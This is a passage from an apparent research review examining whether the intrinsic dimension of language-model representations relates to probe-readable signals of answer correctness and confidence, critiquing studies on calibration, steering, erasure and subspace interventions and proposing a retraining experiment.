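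This problem affects Wang and colleagues less, because they computed the dimension curve on 10,000 training and validation answers for each question-answering dataset and evaluated on a separate test set of 7,405 to 10,000 answers. However, they compare the layer their rule selects with the layer that has the highest AUC, and that layer's lead is also partly due to chance. This slightly exaggerates the gap between the two layers and makes the rule look slightly worse than it is.

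### Holding depth fixed

A stronger test would hold depth fixed, for example by comparing dimension and signal across items within a single layer. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) provide a useful template in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, although they do not measure dimension. They use probes to estimate how strongly a language model supports a statement such as "Oslo is in Norway". They then estimate the belief's stability, which is the share of cases in which that support survives when the statement appears after another one that the model does not reject, such as "Oslo is in Sweden".

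Stability tends to vary with initial support, just as dimension and AUC both vary with depth. Dies and colleagues therefore fitted a flexible curve that predicts stability from support, and tested it on statements left out of the fit. In the median model, support explained between 39 and 47 percent of the variation in stability, depending on the subject area. The variation that support did not explain was similar across models, with a positive correlation in 99 percent of the pairs they compared. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject area, less stable beliefs moved more, on average, under repeated challenges from a user than more stable beliefs with equal initial support.

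With many statements, one can remove a curved trend and still have variation left to study, but five depths are too few for this. The models' results may still not be independent, because all twelve models judged the same statements. Dies and colleagues note that the similarity between models could come from the statements or the probing method.

A comparable study of compression could group questions by subject, estimate the dimension of each group's representations at one layer, and train a probe for each group with the same number of labels. If compression makes correctness easier to read, probes should do better on the groups with lower dimension, after allowing for how often the model answers each group correctly. The groups would have to be large, because dimension estimates from few points are noisy.

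A researcher could also keep depth constant by following the dimension and AUC of one middle layer throughout training, using the 154 public snapshots of each Pythia model. Existing evidence suggests that the relation between the two may change sign. Over depth, dimension falls as the correctness signal grows, whereas over training, Pythia-6.9B's dimension peak and truth signal both grew. But training also has a shared trend, since almost everything about a model changes as it learns. The snapshots would be most informative if dimension and AUC changed abruptly, at different steps in different models.

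Researchers can also compare different models at the same relative depth. In the GPT-2 table, GPT-2-Large has both the highest dimension and the highest AUC of the three models at 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent depth. The first layer is the only depth in the table where the highest dimension goes with the lowest AUC. This pattern appears to contradict the compression view, but the largest model may simply have more dimensions and encode more knowledge.

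Separating the effect of size requires models that differ in dimension for other reasons, and these may be hard to find. Joshi and colleagues report that dimension curves are highly similar across models once aligned by relative depth. Across the models Cho and colleagues studied, dimension differs most in the early layers, where the probes are weakest. Size and instruction tuning also vary together in these models.

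A better analysis of the existing curves would subtract each model's average and the average at each depth from both dimension and AUC. It would then test whether a model with an unusually low dimension at a given depth also has an unusually good probe there. To estimate the uncertainty, researchers should resample whole models rather than single layers. Even a clear result would show only an association, and researchers would have to intervene on dimension to test whether it is causal.

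## Whether probes read truth, confidence or something else

Even if the dimension of a model's representations and the probe's AUC changed at exactly the same layers, that would not show what the probe had detected. The model usually gives the correct answer the highest probability, so a probe that detected only the model's confidence would do well on most question sets. Questions that the model gets wrong with high confidence can distinguish a probe that detects truth from one that detects confidence.

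### Probes and output measures

Cho and colleagues compared a linear probe with three measures of output confidence on TruthfulQA: P(True), semantic entropy over five sampled answers, and token entropy (the spread of the model's next-token probabilities). They also tested contrast-consistent search (CCS), which fits a probe to pairs of opposing answers without correctness labels. The table gives the AUCs.

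| Model | P(True) | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | CCS | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2-Medium | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

On three standard question sets, the gap almost disappeared. For Qwen2-7B, P(True) reached 0.952 on SciQ and the rule based on two class averages reached 0.967. The corresponding scores were 0.931 and 0.963 on FEVER, and 0.925 and 0.914 on CommonsenseQA. Cho and colleagues therefore do not claim that internal signals are better in general.

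That second experiment also covered TruthfulQA, where P(True) had an AUC of 0.48 for Qwen2-7B, compared with 0.64 in the table. The prompt wording may explain the difference, since the second experiment used one template for all four datasets. Both values are far below the probe's AUC.

The comparison is less fair to semantic entropy. P(True) and the probe each rate a particular answer, whereas semantic entropy describes the range of answers a model gives to a question, so it cannot by itself be used to rank two supplied answers to the same question.

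Cho and colleagues also tested a measure related to matrix entropy. LLM-Check, a published detector, scores an answer by the average logarithm of the singular values of a matrix built from its centred token vectors. The score is high when the vectors extend far in many directions. On GPT-2-Large, its best AUC over eight layers was 0.53, compared with 0.79 for the two averages. In this model, the compression of a single answer's tokens was almost no use for predicting whether the answer was correct. The score also depends on the vectors' lengths, so it is not a pure measure of compression.

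### Why misconceptions separate confidence from correctness

A language model learns from its training text which answers tend to follow a question. The most common answer is usually right, so output confidence is a good guide to correctness. But when the most common answer is a misconception, the model repeats it with high probability. Training on text can produce good calibration on average, as Nakkiran and colleagues predict, without preventing such errors.

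A score that reflects only which of two answers a model prefers is as accurate as those preferences. It ranks 95 percent of pairs correctly if the model prefers the correct answer in 95 of 100, but does no better than guessing if the questions are chosen so that the model prefers the wrong answer half the time. By a keyword count, Qwen2-7B's answers were wrong on 56 percent of a held-out part of TruthfulQA, so near-chance performance from P(True) is unsurprising.

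The semantic entropies fit this explanation, averaging 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect answers. If four of five sampled answers have the same meaning and one differs, the entropy is about 0.50 nats, so in both groups the samples for each question nearly always agreed. Cho and colleagues also trained probes to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness, and these probes failed to separate correct from incorrect answers.

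A probe that succeeds on TruthfulQA must therefore detect something other than the model's confidence in its output, whereas a probe could succeed on ordinary questions by detecting confidence alone. Wang and colleagues found that the first peak in dimension marks a good layer for detection, but they trained their detectors on ordinary questions and summaries, so the peak could mark a layer where confidence is easy to detect.

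### Calibration in the late layers

In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) tracked output confidence itself through the network. They projected the residual stream onto the vocabulary after every layer and compared the probability of the top answer with how often it was right. They tested Phi-2, Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral-7B, mostly on questions from MMLU.

They measured the mismatch by expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts $N$ answers into groups $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

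$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90 percent confidence and gets 75 percent of them right, and gives 40 answers with 50 percent confidence and gets half of them right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. The maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any group, is 0.15.

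In Phi-2, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, accuracy on the humanities part of MMLU stayed near 25 percent until layer 22, then rose and levelled off at layer 26. Both measures of calibration error rose between layers 25 and 28 and then fell until layer 31. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi call this a confidence correction phase, in which the model is temporarily overconfident and the last few layers adjust its confidence while its choices barely change.

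Confidence can change without changing accuracy because accuracy depends only on which option has the highest score. If four options have scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the first has a probability of 61 percent. Doubling all the scores raises this to 85 percent, and halving them lowers it to 43 percent, but the first option still has the highest score in each case. Earlier studies found neurons in the final layer that adjust confidence in much this way.

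Joshi, Ahmad and Modi also identify a direction in the residual stream linked to confidence. Small changes along it reduced both calibration errors without lowering accuracy. They consider this weak evidence that a calibration subspace extends over several layers.

A direction that improves calibration need not carry information about which answers are right, because a model can be perfectly calibrated with an AUC of 0.5. Calibration can therefore improve in the late layers even if the correctness signal peaks earlier.

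The late correction in calibration does not fit a simple link with compression. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that matrix entropy rises again from about 85 percent depth, and Phi-2's calibration error falls from about 88 percent. If Phi-2 follows the same entropy pattern, its calibration improves while its token vectors are spreading out again. The calibration errors in earlier layers may also partly reflect the limits of vocabulary projection.

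*On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* applied the tuned lens, which reduces this problem, to 5 models and 12 datasets. The probability of the final answer changed across the layers in largely the same way whether the model was certain or uncertain, so the depth at which an answer emerges is a poor guide to the model's uncertainty about it.

### Where stated confidence forms

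A model that states its confidence might work out the rating only when asked, or it might retrieve an assessment it formed while processing the answer. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested these two possibilities, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA. They gave the model a question and its earlier answer, then asked it to choose a confidence category.

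They focused on two tokens: the line break just after the answer and the colon just before the model's rating. The line break comes before the request for a rating, so any confidence information in its vector must have formed without that request.

The researchers intervened on the residual stream in four ways:

- They added a direction associated with high or low confidence, a method called steering.
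- They replaced the answer's input vectors with averages from other questions, which pushed the stated confidence to the lowest category. Then they restored the original vector at one token and one layer.
- They replaced the vector at one token with an average over high- and low-confidence cases.
- They swapped in the vector from another question, whose answer had received either a similar or a very different rating.

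| Intervention | At the line break | At the colon |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Shifted the rating, most at layers 21–25 | Shifted the rating, most at layers 30–35 |
| Restoring one vector | Partial recovery, most at layer 25 | Almost full recovery, rising sharply after layer 30 |
| Substituting an average | Partial disruption, most at layer 25 | Partial disruption, rising after layer 30 |
| Swapping vectors | Moved the rating towards the other question's, most at layer 26 | Same effect at later layers |

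None of these interventions had a comparable effect at the token just after the line break, so the results do not come from simply disturbing the text somewhere nearby. Swaps between answers with different ratings changed the stated confidence more than swaps between answers with similar ratings, which served as a control for content.

Kumaran and colleagues then traced the route by blocking attention between specific tokens, across twelve consecutive layers at a time. They used a shorter prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 9. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer changed about 20 percent of the ratings, with the largest effect around layers 22 to 28. Blocking attention from the colon to the line break changed about 21 percent, around layers 30 to 36. Blocking attention from the colon directly to the question and answer changed about 10 percent, no more than a control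 did.

The model therefore seems to gather confidence information at the line break and retrieve it at the colon. With the longer prompt, however, blocking the colon's access to the line break had no effect. The information may have passed through the instructions between them, which ran to over a hundred tokens. Kumaran and colleagues regard retrieval as the dominant route in the settings they studied, not necessarily the only one. The line break also played a special role in Qwen 2.5 7B, on mathematics and MMLU questions, and in Magistral Small, a model that writes out its reasoning first. But in Magistral, averaging the vector at the line break had little visible effect, perhaps because the written reasoning gave the information other routes.

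Stated confidence also reflected more than token probabilities. Six measures of the answer's token probabilities explained 10 percent of the variation in the ratings, whereas the vector at the line break explained 38 percent at layer 40. Steering at the token just before the answer, which determines the probabilities for the answer's first word, had no effect on the rating. Kumaran and colleagues infer that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question.

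The additional information does not necessarily make the rating more accurate. Stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Part of the additional variation could reflect the question's topic or style. The swaps also do not show whether the line break carries confidence or correctness, because answers with high ratings were right more often.

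### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) compared signals of accuracy and stated confidence in versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. For accuracy, Miao and Ungar asked the model to solve each problem 50 times and trained a linear probe to predict the share of correct solutions. For stated confidence, they asked the model to rate its chance of success without solving the problem, and trained a second probe to predict the rating. Both probes used the vector at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

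In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probes explained up to 55 percent of the variation in accuracy and 85 percent of the variation in stated confidence. The accuracy and confidence directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model contains a usable estimate of its accuracy that its stated confidence does not reflect.

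The two probes come from different prompts, so the prompts could explain some of the separation between them. A further analysis reduces this concern by finding ten directions for each signal in the same vectors. The average angle between the two sets was 76 to 80 degrees, compared with 79 degrees for random sets of the same size. Removing the ten accuracy directions left 96 to 99 percent of the stated-confidence probe's explanatory power, and removing the ten confidence directions left 72 to 96 percent of the accuracy probe's.

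The two signals can be correlated even though their directions are perpendicular, because the vectors may vary along both directions together. In the same analysis, the strongest correlation between combinations of the two sets of directions was mostly between 0.23 and 0.36, and reached 0.40 at one layer. The signals are therefore distinct but somewhat correlated.

The relation also changed with the prompt. Miao and Ungar subtracted the average vector for low confidence ratings from the average for high ratings, and did the same for accuracy. The similarity between the two resulting vectors reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution. They attribute the reversal to interference from reasoning. However, the joint prompt asks for the rating first, and they report measuring at the end of the prompt, before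 the model has written any reasoning. The instruction to solve the problem may therefore be enough to cause the reversal.

Steering along the confidence direction changed what the model wrote. In Mistral-7B, it moved the average confidence rating on mathematics problems from 65 percent to as low as 23 and as high as 99. To find this direction, Miao and Ungar gave the model the same question with up to 11 different notes, some urging extreme caution and others offering encouragement. The direction may therefore reflect the effect of such notes more than the model's own assessment of a problem.

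They also used the accuracy probe to set the steering strength for each question so that the rating would match the probe's estimate. On mathematics problems, this reduced the calibration error from 14.9–36.0 percentage points to 3.3–10.7. The model therefore contained the information missing from its ratings, although extracting it with the probe required labelled examples.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2027) found a similar gap in five open models. The best probes had an AUC 0.05 to 0.15 higher than stated confidence, both before and after the model answered. They also had lower calibration errors, but that comparison favours the probes because Kale selected the examples so that neither correct nor incorrect answers made up more than 65 percent. The probes could learn the share of correct answers in this selection from their labels, whereas a model that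 was right 90 percent of the time on the full set, and stated 90 percent confidence, would look overconfident on the selected examples.

### Probes that detect the format of a task

A more basic objection is that a probe may detect neither confidence nor correctness. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with probes for types of reasoning in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three datasets, which represented deduction, induction and inference to the best explanation. A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the type of reasoning with 100 percent accuracy. The three groups also had different intrinsic dimensions, estimated at 20.6, 28.5 and 33.6.

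Since each type of reasoning came from a single dataset, the probe could have been detecting the dataset rather than the type of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues removed everything a linear regression could predict from the dataset, the number of answer options and the response length. The probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5 percent, close to chance, and they conclude that format explains the entire separation.

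That conclusion is too strong. When the dataset and the type of reasoning coincide completely, removing the effect of one also removes the linear effect of the other, whatever the probe originally detected, so this design cannot distinguish them. The different dimensions are still a useful warning for research on compression that two groups of texts can differ in dimension merely because they come from different sources.

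Most truth probes avoid the extreme form of this problem. TruthfulQA supplies correct and incorrect answers to the same questions, so a probe cannot infer the label from the dataset or the question. But the correct answers may still differ consistently from the incorrect ones in some way other than correctness.

### Answer labels that coincide with something else

When two properties always occur together in a probe's training data, those data can't show which one the probe uses. For example, Poulis and colleagues' affirmative sentences were true exactly when the city and country belonged together, which probably explains why their early-layer probes failed on negations.

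HaluEval, the collection of true and hallucinated answers, may have a similar problem. A probe on the smallest GPT-2 reached an AUC of 0.977 on HaluEval, but only 0.579 on SciQ and 0.546 on CommonsenseQA. A model with so little usable knowledge of science is unlikely to recognize hallucinations almost perfectly from knowledge alone. The probe could have detected a difference in how the two kinds of answer were written, or a mismatch between the answer and the supporting passage. Probes also fail to transfer between datasets, which fits this objection.

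To check their main results, Cho and colleagues kept both answers to each question in the same part of the data. This prevents the probe from succeeding by memorizing questions, but it does not rule out that the probe relies on features that many correct answers share. Answer length alone gave an AUC of 0.54, and balancing the lengths of the answers reduced the probe's performance by only 1.3 percent, so length is not the main explanation. Correlations with simple properties of the vectors, such as their overall size, stayed below 0.15.

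The paraphrase control is much weaker than its name suggests. Cho and colleagues made four variants of each answer by adding an opening such as "To be precise" or "Simply put". A probe trained on the original answers scored 0.926 on these variants for new questions, close to its usual 0.94, so the opening words make little difference. But the answer itself stayed the same, including the last word, where the researchers take their measurement. The test therefore can't rule out that the probe relies on some feature of the answer's wording that coincides with correctness.

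They also report that differences between correct and incorrect answers accounted for 17 times as much variance as differences between variants. This ratio is less persuasive than it looks, because they measured it in a subspace chosen to separate correct from incorrect answers.

Another of their experiments suggests that wording does matter. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a vector into separate features, on a middle layer of GPT-2. Only 307 of 24,576 features correlated significantly with correctness. Among the strongest, the features linked to incorrect answers activated on hedging and abstract concepts, while those linked to correct answers activated on names, numbers and specific facts. Each feature explained less than 6 percent of the variance, compared with over 35 percent for a linear probe, but a probe can combine many weak cues. A better control would be to rewrite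 the misconceptions with precise names and numbers and the correct answers in vaguer language.

On standard questions, the correct answer may also be the one the model prefers. Cho and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, which they could grade exactly. Their detector scored 0.957 on supplied answers but 0.688 on answers the model had chosen. Many of the supplied wrong answers are ones the model would never give, so a signal of its preference helps reject them. That signal is much less useful when the model has chosen every answer itself.

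Training the detector on one kind of answer and testing it on another may explain some of the drop, but probably not all of it. Kale trained probes on the models' own answers, and their reported gain over stated confidence on mathematics still implies an AUC of only about 0.69. The high scores on supplied answers therefore overstate how well these probes would recognize a model's own mistakes.

Neither format nor preference easily explains the TruthfulQA results. Both answers respond to the same question, and the model's preference is a poor guide to which is correct. CCS also reached 0.80 and 0.85 in the two larger models without labels, so a probe can find a consistent difference between the answers. The controls do not establish whether that difference is between true and false or between a careful correction and a popular belief.

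### Do confidence and correctness become readable at the same depth?

The depths below come from different kinds of measurement, so they give only a rough comparison.

| Signal | Study | Token | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of supplied answers | Cho and colleagues | End of the answer | Best probe at 46–75% in models with at least a billion parameters |
| Correctness of the model's own answers | Kale | End of the rating prompt | Best calibration around layers 16–24 |
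| Stated confidence, formation | Kumaran and colleagues | Line break after the answer | Strongest effects at about 34–42% |
| Stated confidence, retrieval | Kumaran and colleagues | Colon before the rating | Effects from about 48% onwards |
| Output confidence | Joshi, Ahmad and Modi | End of the question | Calibration improves after about 88% in Phi-2 |

Kale tested only every eighth layer and averaged the results by layer number, so each average combines different relative depths. Layers 16 to 24 are at 50 to 75 percent depth in Llama-3.1-8B but at 25 to 38 percent in Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers. The finding that calibration often deteriorates in the final layers is more informative, because the calibration of Phi-2's output confidence improves there.

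Kumaran and colleagues made the closest comparison, training probes for correctness and for stated confidence on the same tokens of the same model. Both signals became readable in earlier layers at the line-break token than at the colon token. Both were also readable at tokens where interventions had no effect, so the layer where a probe first succeeds need not be where the model uses the information.

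Correctness and stated confidence become readable at overlapping depths, although no result shows that they appear at the same layer. Output confidence reaches its final calibration later, at least in Phi-2. The same confidence information also has its effect about ten layers later at the colon than at the line break. A dimension curve measured at one token could therefore match one of these signals and miss the others. To compare them properly, researchers would need to measure all three signals and dimension at the same tokens in one model, using the model's own answers and including questions on which it is confidently wrong.

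## What interventions have tested

Neither probes nor curves over depth can establish a cause. To do that, researchers have to change something inside the model and measure what follows. Experiments of this kind could support three separate claims about compression and correctness:

- The correctness signal affects what the model writes.
- A known mechanism produces the geometry.
- A change in the geometry strengthens or weakens the signal.

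The views that compression makes correctness readable and that the signal depends on the dimension peak both need evidence that geometry affects the signal. Most published interventions instead test whether a signal affects the output.

### Steering the model's answers

Cho and colleagues used three methods, but only steering changed the model's own answers. To steer the model, they trained a probe on the supplied answers to 200 TruthfulQA questions and used its weights as a direction. They scaled this direction to 5 percent of the length of an average residual-stream vector and multiplied it by a strength between −5 and +5. While the model answered the other 617 questions, they added the result to the residual stream at every token, in the layer where the probe did best.

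Qwen2-7B answered 56 percent of the questions wrongly without steering, 61 percent at −5 and 52 percent at +5. The 9.1-point difference between −5 and +5 is about 56 questions. Steering towards "correct", at +5, removed only about 25 errors compared with no steering.

The controls were a random direction and the same random direction with any component along the learned direction removed. The table gives each model's swing in percentage points. A positive number means fewer errors at +5 than at −5.

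| Model | Learned direction | Random direction | Perpendicular direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | +9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | +9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +10.0 | +2.1 | +3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.4 | +1.6 | +0.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

The paper's abstract gives 9.1 points for all six models, but their average is 6.8. With 617 questions, the difference between two error rates has a sampling error of about 2.8 points if the two sets of answers are independent. The swings are more than three times that size in the Qwen models and the smallest Llama model, and between one and two times that size in the other three. Comparing the two answers to each question could give a more sensitive test. In Gemma, both controls changed the error rate at least as much as the learned direction did, but the opposite way.

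The two controls are also nearly identical. In a space of several thousand dimensions, a random direction is already almost perpendicular to any given direction, so removing the overlap barely changes it. If both controls came from the same random draw, as the description implies, they should give nearly equal results, but they differ by 1.4 points in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama-3.1-8B. This shows how much tiny changes in direction can move the score. Steering with many random directions would give a better estimate of this noise.

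The scoring method is a larger concern. Cho and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it shared more words with the correct reference answers than with the incorrect ones. If the correct reference is "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and the incorrect one is "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney" shares six words with each and counts as wrong. Steering could therefore change the score by changing the wording, for example by making the model less likely to mention the misconception it rejects.

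On 300 TruthfulQA questions, this word count agreed poorly with a second judge, Qwen2-7B itself. Cho and colleagues therefore did not report how well their detector works on freely written answers, but the steering result relies on the same word count. Human grading of the steered answers would help settle whether they became more truthful.

If the effect is real, steering along this direction can change the output, but the experiment does not show how much the model relies on the direction without steering. The experiment also covers one layer per model and one dataset. Probes trained on TruthfulQA transfer poorly to other questions, so steering with the same direction might not reduce errors on science questions, for example.

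Other steering results make an effect on output more plausible. Ravfogel and colleagues raised the probability of correct answers after false sentences, and two other groups changed models' stated confidence.

### Removing the signal from stored vectors

Cho and colleagues tested erasure with RLACE, a method that searches for a direction whose removal most impairs a linear probe. Removing that direction from the vectors of five models lowered the AUC from 0.77–0.94 to 0.48–0.51, which is chance level.

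They conclude that the direction is necessary for detecting correctness. That holds for a linear probe, but they don't report how a model answers with the direction removed. It might answer just as well, either because it uses the information in another form or because later layers can recompute it.

The probe's fall to chance is also almost guaranteed. Removing the direction between the average vectors for correct and incorrect answers makes the two averages equal, so every weighted sum of the vector's entries has the same average in both classes. If the classes are normally distributed, any linear probe then has an AUC of 0.5, whether or not the language model uses the direction.

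An older method, iterative nullspace projection, gave a different result. It trains a probe, removes the probe's direction, and repeats the process on what remains. After 32 rounds, the AUC was still 0.75 for Qwen2-7B, 0.73 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.72 for Mistral-7B. This seems odd, because removing a single direction can eliminate the signal.

Suppose the averages of two classes differ by 2 along each of two coordinates, and the spread is 1 along the first coordinate and 2 along the second. The best probe gives the first coordinate four times as much weight because it is less noisy, and reaches an AUC of 0.94. Removing the probe's direction leaves part of the difference between the averages, so a new probe still reaches 0.70. Removing the direction that connects the two averages instead lowers the AUC to 0.50 in one step. The result after 32 rounds of removal could therefore come from a single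 shift in the mean, and does not show that correctness occupies more than 32 directions.

To test whether the model's answers depend on the direction, an experiment would have to remove it at the chosen layer and every later layer while the model generates its answers, and then grade them. The control would remove a different direction along which the vectors vary just as much.

### Swapping subspaces between examples

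Distributed alignment search looks for a small subspace that controls a prediction. It learns a matrix $R$ with $k$ perpendicular columns of length 1. Given the vector $x$ of an incorrect answer and the vector $s$ of a correct one, it replaces the part of $x$ inside the subspace with the matching part of $s$:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x - RR^\top x + RR^\top s$$

If the subspace contains everything the prediction depends on, the prediction for $x_{\text{new}}$ should change from incorrect to correct. Training adjusts $R$ to make this happen as often as possible. With $k = 3$, the method changes the vector's coordinates along three learned axes and leaves the rest unchanged.

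Cho and colleagues varied the number of dimensions, $k$, from 1 to 32 in five models. The AUC was highest with one to five dimensions, and they conclude that the causal effect fits into at most five dimensions. They treat this as their only evidence on the number of causal dimensions, because steering and erasure can each succeed with a single direction.

But the prediction comes from a classifier trained alongside $R$. The researchers ran the search on stored vectors without loading the language model, so no swapped vector reached the model's later layers. The result describes which coordinates the classifier depends on. When Kumaran and colleagues swapped vectors to study stated confidence, however, the model continued from the new vector and wrote a different rating.

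Five dimensions were not clearly better than one either. With one dimension, the AUC was within 0.011 of the best value in every model. In Mistral-7B it was 0.924 with one dimension, 0.927 with three and 0.906 with 32. Differences this small are within the usual variation between rounds of testing. A decline at 32 dimensions could also come from fitting too many directions to too few labels, as in the probe experiments.

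AUC measures this only indirectly. A more direct measure would be how often swapping the dimensions inside the subspace changes the prediction, together with how often swapping everything outside it does. If swapping everything outside the subspace never changed the prediction, that would put an upper limit on how many dimensions matter. Cho and colleagues report neither figure.

### Clear geometry at layers with little effect

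All three methods used the layer where the probe did best, which assumes that a signal has the most influence where it is easiest to read. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this assumption for numbers. It gave six models short sentences containing a number, such as a report of how many cases someone observed, and compared the vectors for different numbers at each layer.

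Numbers that were further apart generally had more distant vectors, but the distance jumped between 9 and 10 and between 99 and 100. Depending on the model, the vectors for 9 and 10 were 1.4 to 2.3 times as far apart as those for other neighbouring numbers. There was no such jump at 15. A formula that included the jump fitted the distances better than one without it at every middle layer of all six models. The geometry therefore separated numbers by how many digits they had, but the Llama, Mistral and Phi models could not reliably classify numbers as having one digit or more than one.

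Cacioli then trained a probe to tell numbers below 10 from larger ones and added the probe's direction to the residual stream of Llama-3-8B-Instruct while the model decided which of two numbers was larger. Accuracy was already almost perfect, so Cacioli measured the model's confidence as the gap between the scores of its two options, which is normally about 8. The table gives the average change in this gap, compared with the change from adding ten random directions of the same length.

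| Layer (of 32) | Learned direction | Random directions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.621 | 0.009 | 70 |
| 8 | 0.242 | 0.006 | 44 |
| 16 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 11 |
| 23 | 0.058 | 0.002 | 34 |
| 27 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 12 |

The jump was clearest near layer 23, but the direction had less than a tenth of the effect there that it had at layer 5. The direction raised confidence at layer 5 and lowered it at layer 8. Cacioli concludes that the layer with the most interpretable geometry is not where the computation happens.

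The length of the push may explain part of the decline. Cacioli set it equal to the size of the probe's weights, and those weights are smaller when the two groups lie further apart. If the gap grows from 1 to 4, the weights shrink to roughly a quarter, so the push would cover about 6 percent of the gap instead of all of it. According to Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, the vectors of ordinary tokens start to lengthen between 40 and 60 percent depth, so the gap could well grow in the later layers. The ratios in the last column partly correct for this because the random directions had the same length as the push. By that measure, the effect at layer 23 was about half that at layer 5, compared with a tenth without the correction.

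The experiment covers one model, and Cacioli describes it as a proof of concept. Judging an answer requires retrieving a fact, which probably takes more layers than reading a digit count from the text, so a correctness direction may have its greatest effect later than layer 5. The steering results also suggest that a correctness direction can change the output at the layer where it is easiest to read. The number study is still a good reason to steer at every layer, using a push equal to a fixed fraction of the distance between the average correct and incorrect vectors. If steering worked best well before the layer where the probe peaks, the geometry at that later layer would be unlikely to explain the model's answers.

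### What no one in this group has measured

The table arranges the interventions by what the researchers changed and what they measured.

| Change | Measurement | Study | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness direction added while the model writes | Errors in its answers | Cho and colleagues | Effect of the signal on output |
| Difference between average true and false vectors added | Probability of the correct answer | Ravfogel and colleagues | Effect of the signal on output |
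| Confidence vectors swapped, or a confidence direction added | Stated confidence | Kumaran and colleagues; Miao and Ungar | Effect of the signal on output |
| Digit-count direction added | Confidence in comparing two numbers | Cacioli | Effect of a number signal on output |
| Correctness direction removed from stored vectors | Probe's AUC | Cho and colleagues | What a linear probe can read |
| Subspace swapped between stored vectors | Classifier's AUC | Cho and colleagues | What a classifier depends on |
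| Share of false texts in the training data | Truth probe | Ravfogel and colleagues | Effect of training data on the signal |
| Massive activation removed | Matrix entropy and attention sinks | Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | Cause of the geometry |
| Width of the layers | Matrix entropy and next-word prediction | Wu and colleagues | Cause of the geometry |
| Intrinsic dimension or matrix entropy | Truth or confidence probe | None of these | Effect of geometry on the signal |

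Removing massive activations gives good evidence for one cause of the geometry. The study of variable-width models comes closest to testing whether geometry affects confidence, but the models' whole architecture was different and the study included no truth probe. The final row is empty for the studies listed, but other research may have filled it.

### An experiment on geometry and truth

A direct test would change the dimension of a model's representations without changing what the model knows. One way is to retrain copies of the same model with a penalty. Let $\hat m$ be Levina and Bickel's estimate of intrinsic dimension at one middle layer, computed over the last-token vectors of several hundred texts, and let $m^*$ be a target. Each copy would minimize

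$$\text{next-token loss} + \lambda\,(\hat m - m^*)^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The estimate depends smoothly on the distances between vectors, so ordinary training can push it up or down. For one copy, the target would be half the original dimension, and for another it would be twice the original. A third copy would keep the original dimension as its target. This copy is the control, because it gets the same extra training without a change in dimension.

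The comparison is fair only if the copies still predict text equally well and answer the same share of questions correctly. Otherwise, a weaker probe could just mean the model had lost knowledge. The penalty should apply a few layers before the probe's usual best layer, so that the experiment tests whether the change affects the signal that later layers compute.

Testing matrix entropy would require a separate set of model copies. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues have already limited the first token's largest values to a chosen range in Pythia-410M, and lower limits generally raised the entropy. A trained model may depend on those values, so each copy would need some retraining with its limit in place until its predictions recovered. The control would get the same retraining without a limit.

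In every copy, the researchers would then measure at each layer:

- the intrinsic dimension, using one answer per question and several neighbourhood sizes
- the matrix entropy, with and without the first token, after equalizing the lengths of the vectors
- the AUC of a newly trained truth probe, with 10 to 400 labels of each kind, on supplied answers and on the model's own
- the AUC of the original model's probe, to see whether the direction has moved
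- the calibration and AUC of output confidence.

The questions should include misconceptions, where a model can be confident but wrong. If lower dimension only makes the signal easier to find, the copies would differ with 25 labels and converge as the number of labels grew.

The five views predict different results:

| View | Dimension halved | Dimension doubled | Massive activation limited |
|---|---|---|---|
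| Compression makes the signal readable | Higher AUC, at least with few labels | Lower AUC | Lower AUC, if compression means low matrix entropy |
| The signal is strongest at the dimension peak | Lower AUC | Higher AUC, with the best layer near the new peak | No clear prediction |
| Direction matters and dimension hardly does | No change with enough labels | No change with enough labels | No change |
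| Low entropy is a by-product of massive activations | No prediction | No prediction | Higher entropy, same AUC |
| The signal comes from compressing the training text | No change while prediction stays equally good | No change while prediction stays equally good | No change while prediction stays equally good |

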